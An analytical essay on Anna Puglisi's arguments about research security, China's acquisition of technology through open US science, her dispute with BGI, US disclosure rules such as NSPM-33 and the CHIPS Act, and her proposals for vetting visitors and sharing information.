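# Anna Puglisi on research security and openness in AI and emerging technology

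## Anna Puglisi's work and the rules she wants to change

Research security means protecting research, including unclassified research, from theft, coercion and hidden foreign influence. Anna Puglisi, a former US National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia, has argued for more of it before committees of both houses of Congress and before Canada's House of Commons. She claims that China's government systematically uses the openness of American science to acquire technology, and that American institutions make this easier by assuming that Chinese companies and universities work like American ones. She wants collaboration to continue, but without the assumption that all of it is good. In *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Puglisi (2024) rejected the label "hawkish" for this view and wrote that a country can encourage international collaboration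 while guarding against a state that exploits it.

Artificial intelligence is one of the fields she has in mind, along with advanced communications and biotechnology, but she has said little about it on its own. In September 2023 she testified at a Senate hearing on recent advances in AI, where, according to CSET's *Anna Puglisi*, she discussed the Department of Energy's laboratories and the threats to their research. In her testimony, she takes no position on AI alignment or on whether developers should publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.

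### Career

Puglisi earned a degree in biology at Indiana University, and later a master's in environmental science. She learned Mandarin, partly in Beijing, and was a visiting scholar in the economics department of Nankai University, where, according to the Hoover Institution, she studied China's science policy and university reforms. At the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the US agency that coordinates work against foreign spying, she advised officials, companies and academics. In 2013 she published *Chinese Industrial Espionage* with William Hannas and James Mulvenon, which Hoover calls the first book on its subject. She has also written many proprietary studies, which outsiders cannot check.

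She then became a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. By September 2024 she was a visiting fellow at Hoover, part of Stanford University. Hoover now lists that post in the past tense. As of August 2026 she was a Technology and Security Fellow at the research organisation RAND and a visiting professor at Texas A&M University, according to the Bush School of Government & Public Service's *Anna Puglisi*. She has also worked in the White House as a senior adviser on biosecurity and biotechnology and as a National Security Council director for technology.

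Puglisi also has a commercial interest in the subject, because stricter rules would probably bring more clients to the consulting firm she founded and runs. The firm helps governments, companies and research bodies secure their technology and staff. She mentioned it at the start of her 2024 testimony.

### The dispute with BGI

In May 2024 CSET published *China, Biotechnology, and BGI*, which Puglisi wrote with a co-author. BGI Group is a Shenzhen genomics company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and runs China's national gene bank. Its affiliate MGI Tech makes gene-sequencing machines. Using financial filings and corporate databases, Puglisi concluded that the Chinese state was the main funder of both companies' operations and expansion, and that most of their shareholders had direct or indirect ties to the Communist Party. BGI told National Review, for its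 article *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm’s Threats*, that she had distorted public financial information and was mistaken in calling the company government-controlled. It said that its state investors resemble American public pension funds that buy stock, and that its founders and executives own the company. The report's ownership figures do not settle the dispute. The 57% of BGI that it says is controlled through traded shares combines the stakes of state-linked investors and investors affiliated with BGI itself, and one founder, Wang Jian, owns 52% of MGI through two investment vehicles, which fits BGI's account. Puglisi's stronger evidence is that state "guidance funds", which exist partly to serve industrial policy, invested in the companies, and that some executives also hold posts in those funds or in state laboratories.

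BGI's lawyers wrote to Puglisi on 17 June 2024, accusing her of defamation and asking her and CSET to retract the report and stop discussing it. MGI's lawyers asked for changes in July. In September she told the House committee that Georgetown had promised support but then refused to indemnify her, or cover the cost of her defence. Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, replied on LinkedIn that the centre and the university stood "fully behind the report" and that she had declined a standing offer of Georgetown's own lawyers. Both accounts can be true because, as National Review noted, indemnity may include paying for a scholar's own lawyer, and a university's interests can differ from the scholar's. Neither company had sued by late September 2024, and CSET still had the report on its website in July 2026. By then BGI Group (2026) had again denied state and military control, after the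 US Department of Defense included it in its latest list of "Chinese military companies".

Puglisi sees the episode as an example of a wider problem. In her account, a researcher who criticises a state-backed company faces an opponent with a nation's resources. The institutions that should support the researcher have reasons not to, because universities want tuition fees and research money, and law firms want clients. She calls this "elite capture", and expects people who see it happen to start tempering what they write. The full text of the CSET report lists what she thinks an open system requires: integrity, transparency about data and funding, and sharing knowledge while protecting inventors' rights. By that standard, a company that disputes a paper should publish its own figures. She told the committee that BGI and MGI had not done so and had gone after her instead.

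Much of this rests on Puglisi's word alone. She says that Murdick gave her email address to a Chinese official in September 2023, and that a first secretary at the Chinese embassy then wrote to criticise her earlier testimony. The official objected above all to her complaint that scientific collaboration with China lacks reciprocity (comparable access for each side to the other's data, people and facilities). She also says that people at CSET called some of her points a "dog-whistle" and asked her to cut her criticism of Western financial databases. BGI has since used the "dog-whistle" remark against her, but it took the remark from her testimony, so this does not confirm her account. She finds it suspicious that CSET's internal comments resembled the arguments of the companies' lawyers, but CSET and the lawyers might equally have noticed the same weak points. In a second version of her written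 statement, Puglisi refers more cautiously to the companies' "apparent ties" to the government, rather than their "ties".

Other Americans have faced similar treatment. At the hearing transcribed in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *How the CCP Uses the Law to Silence Critics* (2024), witnesses and members described suits by the carmaker BYD against Scott Paul, head of a manufacturing association, and by the chipmaker YMTC against the scholar Roslyn Layton. Jill Goldenziel of the National Defense University, who believes that China wages "legal warfare", told the hearing that more research was needed to know whether Beijing directs such cases, and that many actions by Chinese companies in American courts may be ordinary business litigation.

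### The rules on open research

In the BGI report, Puglisi also argued that existing legal tools such as export controls and tariffs will probably fail to correct the imbalance in biotechnology, because a technology at an early stage has not yet produced goods to trade. Know-how, expertise and data matter at that stage, and these are largely in laboratories that American policy has deliberately kept open.

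That policy goes back to the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, which the Reagan administration issued out of concern about the Soviet bloc. It protects fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development and production. If national security requires control over the results of federally funded fundamental research, the agency may use only classification, and must decide whether to classify before awarding the grant. It must also review its grants periodically. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report such research if it is unclassified, unless a statute provides for it.

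The directive drew on a National Academy of Sciences study, begun in 1982 under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to this. The directive added that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry drew closer. Puglisi in effect argues that this problem has developed, with China in the Soviet Union's place. NSDD-189 offers little help against it because it sorts information into classified and open but contains nothing about people, such as who else pays a researcher or what that researcher has promised a second employer.

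Export controls restrict some goods and knowledge that are neither secret nor fully open. A company or laboratory needs a government licence to send certain listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain destinations. The requirement can also apply inside the United States, because explaining controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Most university science is exempt. According to Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021), NSDD-189 was intended to keep both the conduct of fundamental research and the resulting information free of deemed-export restrictions. A laboratory that accepts limits on publication loses this exemption, because its work no longer fits the definition of fundamental research. Puglisi's diagnosis therefore needs correcting, since export law already covers know-how as well as goods. Early-stage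 knowledge goes uncontrolled mainly because work that scientists intend to publish is exempt.

The next big change, which concerned people, came in January 2021, when President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). The Biden administration endorsed it and published guidance on carrying it out a year later, according to the University of Oklahoma's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33*. The memorandum keeps the 1985 definition of fundamental research and affirms the value of openness. It also lists China among the governments that exploit open research without reciprocating, and requires every agency that funds research to find out what other obligations its researchers have.

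The main tool is disclosure. The scientists who lead a federal grant, their key colleagues, agency programme officers and researchers in government laboratories must all declare their employers and affiliations, their other sources of support, their positions, and any part in programmes sponsored by foreign governments. Peer reviewers and members of advisory panels must declare everything except other support. The categories are broad. Support includes free laboratory space and visiting students whose salaries come from elsewhere, and positions include unpaid honorary titles. Researchers are to update their declarations every year. Those who violate the rules can lose the grant, a federal job or their eligibility for future funding, and an intentional falsehood can bring criminal penalties.

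Two definitions in NSPM-33 matter to all of Puglisi's proposals. A conflict of commitment arises when someone takes on obligations to a second employer or sponsor that compete with duties to the first. The memorandum includes promises to improperly share information with one party or withhold it from another, as well as the more familiar conflicts over working hours. A talent programme is a foreign state's scheme to recruit scientists or students of any citizenship with rewards such as cash, research funds, free travel and titles. Some programmes let recruits keep their American jobs and grants while they work for the foreign institution. Federal employees who take part in research may not join a talent programme unless their agency grants an exemption. Agencies must also vet foreign visitors to government research facilities and track their access, and consular officers may consider a visa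 applicant's funding, past research and participation in talent programmes.

A company that pays for its own research and uses no federal laboratory does not have to file a declaration under these provisions, whether it works on AI or anything else. Graduate students and junior staff do not have to file unless they count as key personnel or an agency decides to include them. Disclosure also depends on honesty, and NSPM-33 itself notes that some talent programmes tell their recruits to keep quiet.

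The memorandum also allowed professors with federal grants to keep talent contracts if they declared them. Congress tightened these rules in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which also wrote the ban for staff of federal research agencies into statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies*, grant-holders must disclose talent contracts, and agencies must, as far as practicable, have universities keep participants in "malign" programmes off federally funded projects. Research proposals must include a certification about such participation. Under the U.S. Code, institutions that receive awards must also train their researchers in the risks.

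According to Northwestern University's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program*, a talent programme is "malign" under the CHIPS and Science Act if it is sponsored by a country of concern and involves at least one listed practice. These practices include unauthorised transfer of intellectual property, pressure to enrol other researchers, a contract that the participant cannot end, and concealment from the American employer. The Act names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern. University scientists may still accept a talent contract that does not meet both conditions, as long as they declare it. The Act also requires the Department of Energy, which oversees 17 national laboratories, to develop tools for judging risk, such as a matrix of sensitive technologies, according to AAU's *The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (H.R. 4346) Research Security Provisions* (2022).

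These measures are harder to apply to informal ties. A visiting student or businessperson may take home unclassified know-how from an openly publishable project without having signed a talent contract or needed an export licence. Puglisi calls such a person a "non-traditional collector" when a state acquires technology through them. The disclosure rules also don't provide the reciprocity she asks for, because an American scientist can declare every foreign tie correctly and still get no access to the foreign partner's data.

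## How she says open research is exploited

Puglisi begins with the Chinese state, then turns to individual researchers. If she describes that state correctly, much of the technology that leaves American laboratories leaves legally, and agencies that look for crimes will miss it. She made this case most fully to the Senate energy committee, in September 2023 and February 2025.

### A state that treats technology as its own

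In *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources*, Puglisi (2023) wrote that Beijing views technology, and the research base needed to develop it, as a national asset. She quoted China's leader, Xi Jinping, who said in 2016 that "science and technology is a national weapon". She also cited several state plans. The plan for 2006 to 2020 relied on scientists returning from abroad, foreign collaborators and the research laboratories that international companies had opened in China. A 2017 plan dealt with "military-civil fusion", the policy of having the armed forces and the civilian economy draw on the same research, in fields such as quantum computing and neuroscience. By her account, the planners often want technology that fills a gap, such as materials for aircraft, or gives China control of a supply chain, even if it is not the newest.

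She concludes that an American partner can learn little from whether a Chinese institution is labeled civilian or private. A university may do civilian work and a company may have private owners, but the state can still pass on to the military whatever they learn. American visa and export rules often depend on whether the recipient has military ties, and they make exceptions for civilian uses, but she argues that to the Chinese leadership "every civilian use is also a potential military use".

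The plans are good evidence of what China's leaders want, but weaker evidence of how far each university or company complies. Puglisi (2025) in effect acknowledged this in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources*, where she wrote that the Communist Party controls these organizations "at varying levels".

### Legal, illegal and extralegal transfer

Puglisi sorts the ways China acquires technology into three groups. Legal transfer includes buying technology, investing in companies, attending conferences, and enrolling at universities with ties to the Department of Energy. Illegal transfer includes hacking, copyright infringement, breach of contract, and reverse engineering with knowledge gained from the department's laboratories. Her extralegal group includes Chinese professional associations, student and scholar associations, technology transfer forums, consulting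 companies, university-linked "innovation parks", and centres in China for researchers who return from overseas.

Her case depends heavily on the extralegal group, but she defines it loosely, listing organisations rather than acts. A professional association may help its members find jobs, or it may introduce an engineer to a recruiter who wants the employer's process data. Puglisi argues that China often uses legitimate forums as a way into such "grey" work. She counts about 200 ethnic Chinese professional associations abroad, many of which expatriates founded on their own. Some 61% of them exchange technical information, bring scientists to China or contribute to talent programmes. The 61% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because professional societies exist to exchange technical information. Half of the associations advertise their support for China only on the Chinese-language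 versions of their websites, which is more suggestive.

She has firmer evidence of organisation on the Chinese side. Between 1994 and 2020, central authorities issued about two dozen major notices to make foreign technology easier to obtain. They offered subsidies for short-term returnees, rewards for transferring patents or proprietary technology, and support for "dual base" arrangements, in which a scientist keeps a laboratory abroad and mirrors its research in China. Puglisi says about 2,000 parks and transfer centres serve this system, up from fewer than 300 in a 2010 study, though the newer figure comes from unpublished CSET research.

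### Collectors, contracts and the duty to share

Most of the people who carry the knowledge are not spies. According to the National Academies' *The Nature of the Geopolitical Challenge* (2025), Puglisi told a workshop that her research led to the term "non-traditional collector". These collectors have a legitimate reason to be in the laboratory and enough training to know what is worth taking.

Talent programmes supply the incentive. Puglisi cites one from 2004 called, in English, "Help Our Motherland through Elite Intellectual Resources from Overseas". A 2016 plan aimed to bring in 1,000 foreign manufacturing experts and emphasised recruiting from "famous overseas companies". *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) reproduces the forms on which Chinese institutions tell the science ministry what they need. An institution that wants a foreign expert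 ticks whether the recruit should bring a project, a technology or funds, whether it will consider only ethnic Chinese candidates, and whether the work is part-time lecturing, consulting or something else. On a separate form for technology, it must state whether the foreign partner faces export restrictions. The form does not show whether the ministry asks this to avoid restricted goods or to find a way around the restrictions.

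Puglisi says that the great majority of people of Chinese ethnicity play no part in this and that China's conduct exposes them to unjustified suspicion. The programmes also increasingly recruit people with no Chinese background.

Puglisi argues that Chinese law can compel people to collect information against their will. She cites four laws passed between 2015 and 2017, the best known being the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Its Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with the law". She takes this to mean that Chinese visitors to an American laboratory must hand over data if a Chinese body asks, regardless of the laboratory's restrictions or who owns the data.

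The wording does not go quite that far. Article 7 mentions neither research data nor foreign owners. She also quotes provisions from the other laws. One applies to network operators and another to terrorism, but Article 77 of the National Security Law is broader and requires citizens to give security and military authorities the support they need. The exact wording may matter little to a scientist whose parents live in China, and Puglisi told the Senate in 2023 that the pressure on people with families there is part of the problem. In earlier testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, which CSET published, she said that Chinese scientists must respond to such requests "regardless of their personal views". The laws establish a risk, but its size is unclear because she does not say how often officials have made such demands of scientists in American laboratories.

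### Why American defences miss it

Puglisi testified in 2025 that China targets research while it is still unclassified and before export controls apply. American counterintelligence concentrates instead on intelligence officers, illegal acts and military end users. "We're set up to fight the Soviets," she told the 2023 hearing, according to Rev's *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*.

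If a visiting researcher from a civilian Chinese university joins an unclassified project, counterintelligence databases probably contain nothing on them because, as Puglisi notes, non-traditional collectors rarely appear there. Export rules mostly exempt the work because the group intends to publish it. If the visitor then goes home and uses what they learned, prosecutors may have no crime to charge. Every check would have worked as intended, but the knowledge would still have gone to a state that planned to get it. Puglisi told the National Academies workshop that the United States can have a problem even where it has nothing to prosecute.

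The same description fits an ordinary visiting scientist who learned something and went home, which is what exchanges are for. Exploitation differs in that a state directed or paid for the transfer, or the visitor broke a promise to the host. An observer usually cannot tell from the transfer alone whether either happened. Puglisi's argument therefore supports finding out more about visitors' obligations, but not counting every departure as a loss.

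### What a published paper leaves out

In Puglisi's view, China takes the part of basic research that requires the most time and money: the data, the knowledge of how to do something, and often the knowledge of what doesn't work. She said this at a February 2025 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). Senator James Risch, who wanted to "slam the door" on Chinese visitors, had said it was too late to do anything about open science because the results were all over the internet. Puglisi replied that she supports open science but that "not everything is shared".

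She had made a related point in 2023, when Senator John Hoeven asked how to stop rivals from copying an American AI product. She said copying is a problem, but a person can copy or translate something without understanding it. American protections focus on tangible things, while the buyer of a copied product still needs someone who knows how to use it. On this view, talent programmes and product theft complement each other.

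Suppose a university group trains an AI model to predict faults in a power grid, then publishes the model's design and final accuracy. The paper leaves out the sensor records, which the group spent two years cleaning. It also leaves out the group's notes on thirty failed training runs, most of which failed because of a miscalibrated sensor that made early versions look better than they were. A visiting student who takes the records and notes home could save a second group most of those two years. With only the paper, the second group would probably repeat the same mistakes.

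This answers the objection, because a laboratory can publish its research and still lose something. But Puglisi's word "stolen" covers very different conduct. If the student copied the records, they may have broken an agreement with the university, which could discover the copying from its file logs. If the student only remembers why the runs failed, that is ordinary learning, and a laboratory can prevent it only by keeping students out. How much is left to take also varies by project. Some AI researchers release their code, data and training records, so a visitor to their group has much less of an advantage over a careful reader.

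Puglisi said little else about AI at the 2023 hearing. Senator Joe Manchin described an exercise in which students without scientific training got chatbots to suggest potential pandemic pathogens and ways to make them. She answered that many biological steps lie between having a genetic sequence and causing large-scale harm. She called misinformation made with AI tools a growing issue, and said training an AI workforce should begin in school and include people without advanced degrees. In her written statement, she listed AI among the industries China wants to build, and quoted Xi as saying in 2018 that China must control the technology. She did not discuss at the hearing how companies should protect trained models from theft.

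### The 642 projects

The study that Puglisi wrote with Ryan Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein is her most systematic evidence on which technologies China seeks. China's science ministry employs more than 140 "science and technology diplomats" at embassies and consulates in at least 52 countries. The ministry collects information on what Chinese firms and institutes lack. The diplomats look for foreigners who have it, host matchmaking events and publish a monthly bulletin of "international technological cooperation opportunities". Puglisi and her coauthors reviewed every opportunity published from 2015 to 2020, a total of 642 projects from 335 companies, universities, institutes and individuals in 37 countries. They call the result a wish list, but each entry is a foreign technology that diplomats recommended to Chinese firms, rather than a request from a Chinese buyer.

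In her 2023 testimony Puglisi said that more than half of the projects concerned biotechnology or AI. The study itself puts the share at half, and its percentages are approximate. It lists 190 biotechnology projects as 25% of the total, but 190 out of 642 is nearly 30%. It identifies 171 AI projects, or 27%, by searching the descriptions for Chinese keywords. These include "deep learning" and "computer vision", but also the words for "automatic", "prediction", "unmanned" and "robot", so the automatic floor-cleaning machine on the list could count as AI. Some projects may also belong to both groups, which would lower the combined share. In a separate task, two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 entries by industry and agreed on 67. The study is still good evidence that Chinese diplomats were interested in AI.

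To find out whether the recommendations had any effect, Fedasiuk and colleagues drew 30 cases at random from the 81 company projects listed in 2015 and 2016. They judged that 14 of the companies had formed a partnership with a Chinese firm or otherwise exposed their intellectual property. Eight had not, and they lacked the information to judge the other eight. Some of the 14 fit the theory well. Drylet, an American firm that sells wastewater treatment products, signed an agreement with a Chinese company about 13 months after the Houston consulate recommended it.

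Others fit it badly. One South Korean firm qualified because it attended a conference in Chengdu, and a British firm qualified because one of its developers left for an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. An Austrian company had shown its aircraft design in Shanghai more than three years before the embassy's report. Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether the diplomats caused the deals that came before the reports. They also had no comparison group of similar companies that the diplomats never mentioned, and many technology companies do business in China without diplomats' help.

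The AI examples are mixed in the same way. In January 2016 Chinese diplomats recommended Leuven Instruments, a Belgian supplier of chipmaking equipment. Eleven months later the company set up a joint venture with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is close to what Puglisi describes. Senstone, a Ukrainian start-up with a wearable device that transcribes speech, was itself seeking $2 million from foreign investors when the Houston consulate listed it. It began manufacturing in Shenzhen that summer, and its chief executive later complained about costs and delays there.

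The list is also weaker evidence about American laboratories than Puglisi's use of it before the energy committee might suggest. Only 77 of the 642 projects, or 12%, were in the United States, compared with 112 in Russia. Where the reports identified the type of institution, half of the projects were at companies and 31% at universities. More than 80 were at government-sponsored laboratories, but the study does not name the United States among their host countries. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe the list as "a signal of intent, not capability".

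### How much China took

Most of Puglisi's evidence, such as plans, forms, laws and bulletins, can establish that the Chinese government wants foreign technology and has built a large organisation to get it, but not how much it obtained through open research, what that was worth, or how much Chinese scientists would have worked out anyway. Puglisi partly concedes this. She told the National Academies workshop that better ways are needed to measure both the threat and the benefits of collaboration. When Senator James Justice asked her in 2025 how much the national laboratories work with seven Chinese universities that have close military ties, she said she had not done the empirical research to give exact numbers.

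Some of her numbers are old. In 2023 she said that China's science and technology intelligence service, which has searched for useful foreign technology since 1958, had 100,000 workers. That figure comes from a 2019 Chinese article, and she compares it with a figure of 60,000 from 1985. She also says the service's budget can exceed what the state spends on research and development, but her source is an article from 2006 and she gives no amounts for either. She discusses the service under "open source exploitation", so much of its work is presumably reading published material, and the size of its staff is a sign of serious effort but poor evidence of theft.

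Any estimate of the loss would also have to account for the people who stay. Geraldine Richmond, a former under secretary at the Department of Energy, told the 2025 hearing that 88% of Chinese citizens remained in the United States five years after graduating, and 81% after ten. These graduates mostly add to American research, so the number of Chinese students is a poor guide to the number of collectors. Their staying doesn't refute Puglisi, because a scientist with a dual-base arrangement can transfer knowledge without moving back.

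### What America gets in return

Puglisi also complains that scientific agreements with China too often lack reciprocity, failing to give Americans Chinese data, access to China's most advanced institutions, or contact with its scientists free of government interference. She told the Senate in 2023 that the United States had for too long looked the other way when China did not honour the details of these agreements. An exchange can be legal and still benefit one side much more, so her complaint does not depend on proving theft.

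The evidence for this claim is plausible but incomplete. At the 2025 hearing, Senator Tom Cotton said that about 8,000 of the 40,000 foreign scientists in the national laboratories were Chinese or Russian, and asked how many Americans worked at equivalent sites in those countries. Puglisi did not have the number. Cotton said that there was "zero reciprocity", but Richmond told the hearing that she had been through Chinese laboratories in 2010. Puglisi argued that China has since been restricting foreigners' access to its data and academic papers. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, partly supports her. It favours scientific engagement with China and warns against broad American barriers, but finds that China's strict data rules and political controls make foreign researchers hesitant to commit themselves there.

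Reciprocity has probably become more valuable since the diplomats compiled their bulletins. According to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026), China has advanced so quickly in several strategic sectors that it may now need its own system to keep critical technologies from leaving the country. American scientists therefore have more to gain from access to Chinese laboratories than they did in 2015, and Beijing has more reason to deny it.

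## Her proposals for disclosure, vetting and new institutions

Puglisi wants American science to stay open but to choose its partners more carefully. She rejects both "closing our eyes" and "closing our doors" because she thinks each helps China. She told the Senate energy committee in 2023 that if the country closes its doors, it loses the contributions of foreign-born scientists and discredits every other effort to deal with the problem.

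### Who benefits

Many researchers see the new security rules as punitive, and some call them xenophobic. Puglisi therefore proposed in 2025 that the debate cover benefits as well as risks. She asks separately whether a collaboration benefits the individual researcher, their institution, and the government and taxpayers who fund the work. A professor may gain money, prestige, cheap labour and access to equipment from a partnership in which the university loses its unpublished data.

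Separating these interests is useful because the professor, who may gain the most, is often the one who proposes the partnership. But Puglisi does not say how to weigh one party's gain against another's loss, or who should decide. The taxpayer's benefit is especially hard to judge in advance. She notes that the lithium-ion battery took 30 years to go from discovery to development, so an early reviewer might have seen little in that research for the public. Her test also leaves out the benefit to people in other countries, which scientists do raise. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, Senator Risch complained at the 2025 hearing that scientists tell him their knowledge "helps everybody".

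### Disclosure and the eight questions

Puglisi's first practical request, in 2023, was for fuller reporting of Chinese government money, talent programmes and dual appointments. A scientist with a talent contract often serves two organisations, which she says creates a conflict of interest at best and sometimes leads to fraud. Federal grant-holders must already declare most such ties under NSPM-33 and the CHIPS and Science Act. She would also require more reporting of the foreign money that universities, research institutes, and state and local governments receive.

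A declaration is of little use unless someone knows what to look for in it. In February 2025 Puglisi listed eight questions for officials who decide on funding or on access to the national laboratories:

1. Does a foreign party own or control the organisation?
2. Does the organisation or individual have criminal or regulatory problems?
3. Will the work create dependencies in supply chains?
4. Will the individual have access to sensitive equipment, supplies or data?
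5. Does the individual have ties to a malign talent programme, or another conflict of commitment?
6. What foreign funding is involved, in money or in kind?
7. Is there worrying conduct over patents, such as filing abroad without the Energy Department's collaborators?
8. Are there ties to foreign organisations or collaborators that are on specified lists or have specified characteristics?

Most of this was probably not new. The Department of Energy already had an office for Research, Technology and Economic Security (RTES), which vets applicants for the department's grants and loans. *Protecting American Innovation* (2026), the testimony of Ison, a senior official at the department, describes what RTES looks for in terms that match several of Puglisi's questions almost word for word. She had called the office's work "a good start", so she probably took the questions from its practice. She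 adds the proposal to use them for access to the laboratories as well as for funding. She also wants all agencies to start with the same information, even if some will accept more risk than others.

### A national centre for open-source information

National laboratories, federal agencies and universities do not currently start with the same information. Senator Cotton told the 2025 hearing that a foreign scientist rejected by one national laboratory can apply to another. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories in the first Trump administration, described a Chinese national who used a job at one of them to join an important quantum project at another federal agency. The Department of Energy had to warn that agency afterwards. Universities are in a weaker position because they lack the counterintelligence staff that the laboratories have.

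Puglisi proposes a national centre to collect open-source information about research networks, leading institutions around the world and their connections to "malign actors". Universities and laboratories would consult it before agreeing to a collaboration. She would place it in the government or in a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs for the government. It would work with the intelligence agencies but not belong to them. Using open sources makes sense given her account of non-traditional collectors, who rarely appear in counterintelligence databases but may well appear in Chinese publications and company records.

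CSET had earlier proposed a similar institution, a "research security clearinghouse" that would also supply open-source information and help researchers make their own decisions. Its leaders would come from universities, business and philanthropy as well as government, and it would have a presence in the main research hubs. CSET gave three reasons for sharing control. About 75% of American research and development has no federal funding, so the government has little authority over it. Officials often know too little about the research to protect it. Many scientists also distrust law enforcement, so the clearinghouse would give them a non-punitive way to contact federal officials.

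Puglisi's version would make it easier to set one national standard, but it would do less to reduce distrust. A scientist worried about a colleague's contract may hesitate to ask a government body for advice, even one outside the intelligence agencies. The disclosure rules also mostly leave out companies that pay for their own research, and CSET's clearinghouse would be better placed to help them.

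### A fast lane for trusted countries

Stricter checks on everyone would slow work with allies. Puglisi therefore proposes a "PreCheck" lane, named after the faster security line at American airports. Participating countries would agree on standards for visiting researchers and students, with a way to verify compliance. Collaborations among these countries would then get quicker approval.

The idea seems to have come from Norbert Holtkamp, a physicist at Stanford's SLAC accelerator laboratory who, according to the Hoover Institution, belonged to a working group on the benefits and risks of international collaboration. Puglisi's testimony refers readers to his Hoover essay for the fuller proposal. She was also at Hoover and may have contributed, but she does not claim the idea. In *Innovation Nation* (2025), a short talk, Holtkamp says non-members would face stricter reviews and have limited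 access to data, staff and facilities, which would encourage them to join. He presents the scheme as a way to preserve the openness of NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research, and to spare American institutions much of the vetting they now do.

Unlike an airport, which clears individual travellers, this scheme would mainly clear countries. That is a problem because a German professor can sign a Chinese talent contract as easily as an American professor can. Dabbar told the 2025 hearing that Chinese visitors had gone to a laboratory in Germany to obtain technology invented at an American national laboratory. A fast lane would therefore require member countries to check their own researchers' outside obligations about as well as the United States does, and to share what they find.

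### Reciprocity and investment

Puglisi wants China's access to American facilities and data to depend on whether it keeps its side of scientific agreements. She calls this a "leverage point". For example, if both countries agreed to share climate records and China didn't provide its own, Chinese scientists would lose time on American instruments until it did. She says China currently faces no consequences for breaking such a promise.

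The policy would first hurt individual scientists, who cannot make their government release anything. It would also do little for security, since even a fully reciprocal exchange can reveal something the host wanted to keep secret. Its purpose is to make exchanges fairer, and it will work only if China wants access to the American facilities more than it wants to protect its own data.

Puglisi's last proposal is to spend more at home, because "we can't protect what we don't have". She wants better science teaching in schools and paid research experience for undergraduates who would otherwise have to take other jobs. She also wants better facilities, so that American scientists do not have to go to a rival country to do their work. More American graduates would also help with vetting, because laboratories that depend on foreign students for much of their research would find it easier to turn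 a risky applicant away.

### A visiting AI researcher

Suppose a researcher from a civilian Chinese university is spending a year with an American professor. The two ask a Department of Energy laboratory for time on its supercomputer to train an AI model that predicts how turbine alloys behave at high temperatures. They want to use published measurements and a larger, unpublished set from the laboratory. A Chinese state scholarship pays the visitor's living costs. The visitor has declared the scholarship, has no talent contract or patents, and comes from a university that is not on any American list.

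The professor benefits because someone else is paying a skilled colleague. The laboratory gains a useful model but might lose control of its measurements. Taxpayers pay for the computing time and get a published result, which a Chinese turbine maker could also use. That matters because Puglisi named heavy-duty gas turbines in her 2023 testimony as a technology in which China has a gap. The test shows where these interests diverge but does not produce a decision.

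Five of the eight questions raise no concern. The visitor has no criminal record, talent contract, suspicious patents or listed partners, and the project creates no obvious dependence on a supplier. The other three raise concerns because the Chinese state controls the university and funds the scholarship, and the project needs unpublished data. But state control and state scholarships are common in Chinese academia, so they reveal little about this visitor.

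Puglisi told the 2025 hearing that it was important to "focus on the behavior", and the visitor passes by that standard. But she also argues that Chinese law can compel any citizen to hand over data, whatever their own views. If she is right, a clean record cannot remove the risk, because an official might still demand data from the visitor later. Applied consistently, this argument would exclude every Chinese citizen from any work worth protecting, however well they had behaved.

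Puglisi says that "sometimes you can't 'get to yes'" because of the topic's sensitivity or the affiliations of the people and institutions involved. She blames this on the Chinese government's choices rather than American policy.

The part about sensitive topics is a reasonable answer. A laboratory cannot know whether a visitor would resist pressure from an official, but it can limit what the visitor could hand over. The laboratory could approve a model trained only on the published measurements, if it was also willing to let the finished model go to China. If the project would be worthless without the unpublished data, the laboratory would have to refuse. The fourth question, about access, therefore matters more here than anything in the visitor's past.

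The part about affiliations is harder to apply because Puglisi does not say how much Communist Party control should rule out a partner, though she accepts that this control varies. If any state control is enough, her standard would exclude every Chinese public university, and behaviour would matter only when judging people from elsewhere.

### What exists in 2026

In 2026 the visitor's chances would depend partly on the laboratory. Congress has barred citizens of China and three other countries from the non-public areas of sites that work on nuclear weapons, unless they get a waiver. The department reviewed everyone affected at its three nuclear weapons laboratories and, according to Ison, revoked access for all but three people. Elsewhere, visitors from sensitive countries get extra counterintelligence vetting, and the department has a new questionnaire for unclassified visits. It also uses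 a "risk matrix" of unclassified technologies, including AI, to decide what controls a foreign visit or partnership needs.

RTES staff now check each call for proposals before the department publishes it, examine the applicants, and monitor the project throughout for changes in staff, ownership or foreign ties. In riskier fields, researchers may have to disclose up to ten years of their past. The department is nevertheless reviewing its whole approach. In December 2025, two congressional committees accused it of failing to secure its research, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Investigation Reveals Energy Department Collaborated with China's Military on Research* (2025).

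Agencies have also harmonised their disclosure forms, according to *Protecting American Innovation* (2026), testimony by Keiser, the research security chief at the National Science Foundation (NSF). They have been slower to agree on a single certificate that a university could use to show all of them it has a proper security programme. In *Research Security* (2025), her testimony from that December, Keiser expected the 14 departments and agencies involved to agree in early 2026, but in July they were still developing the process.

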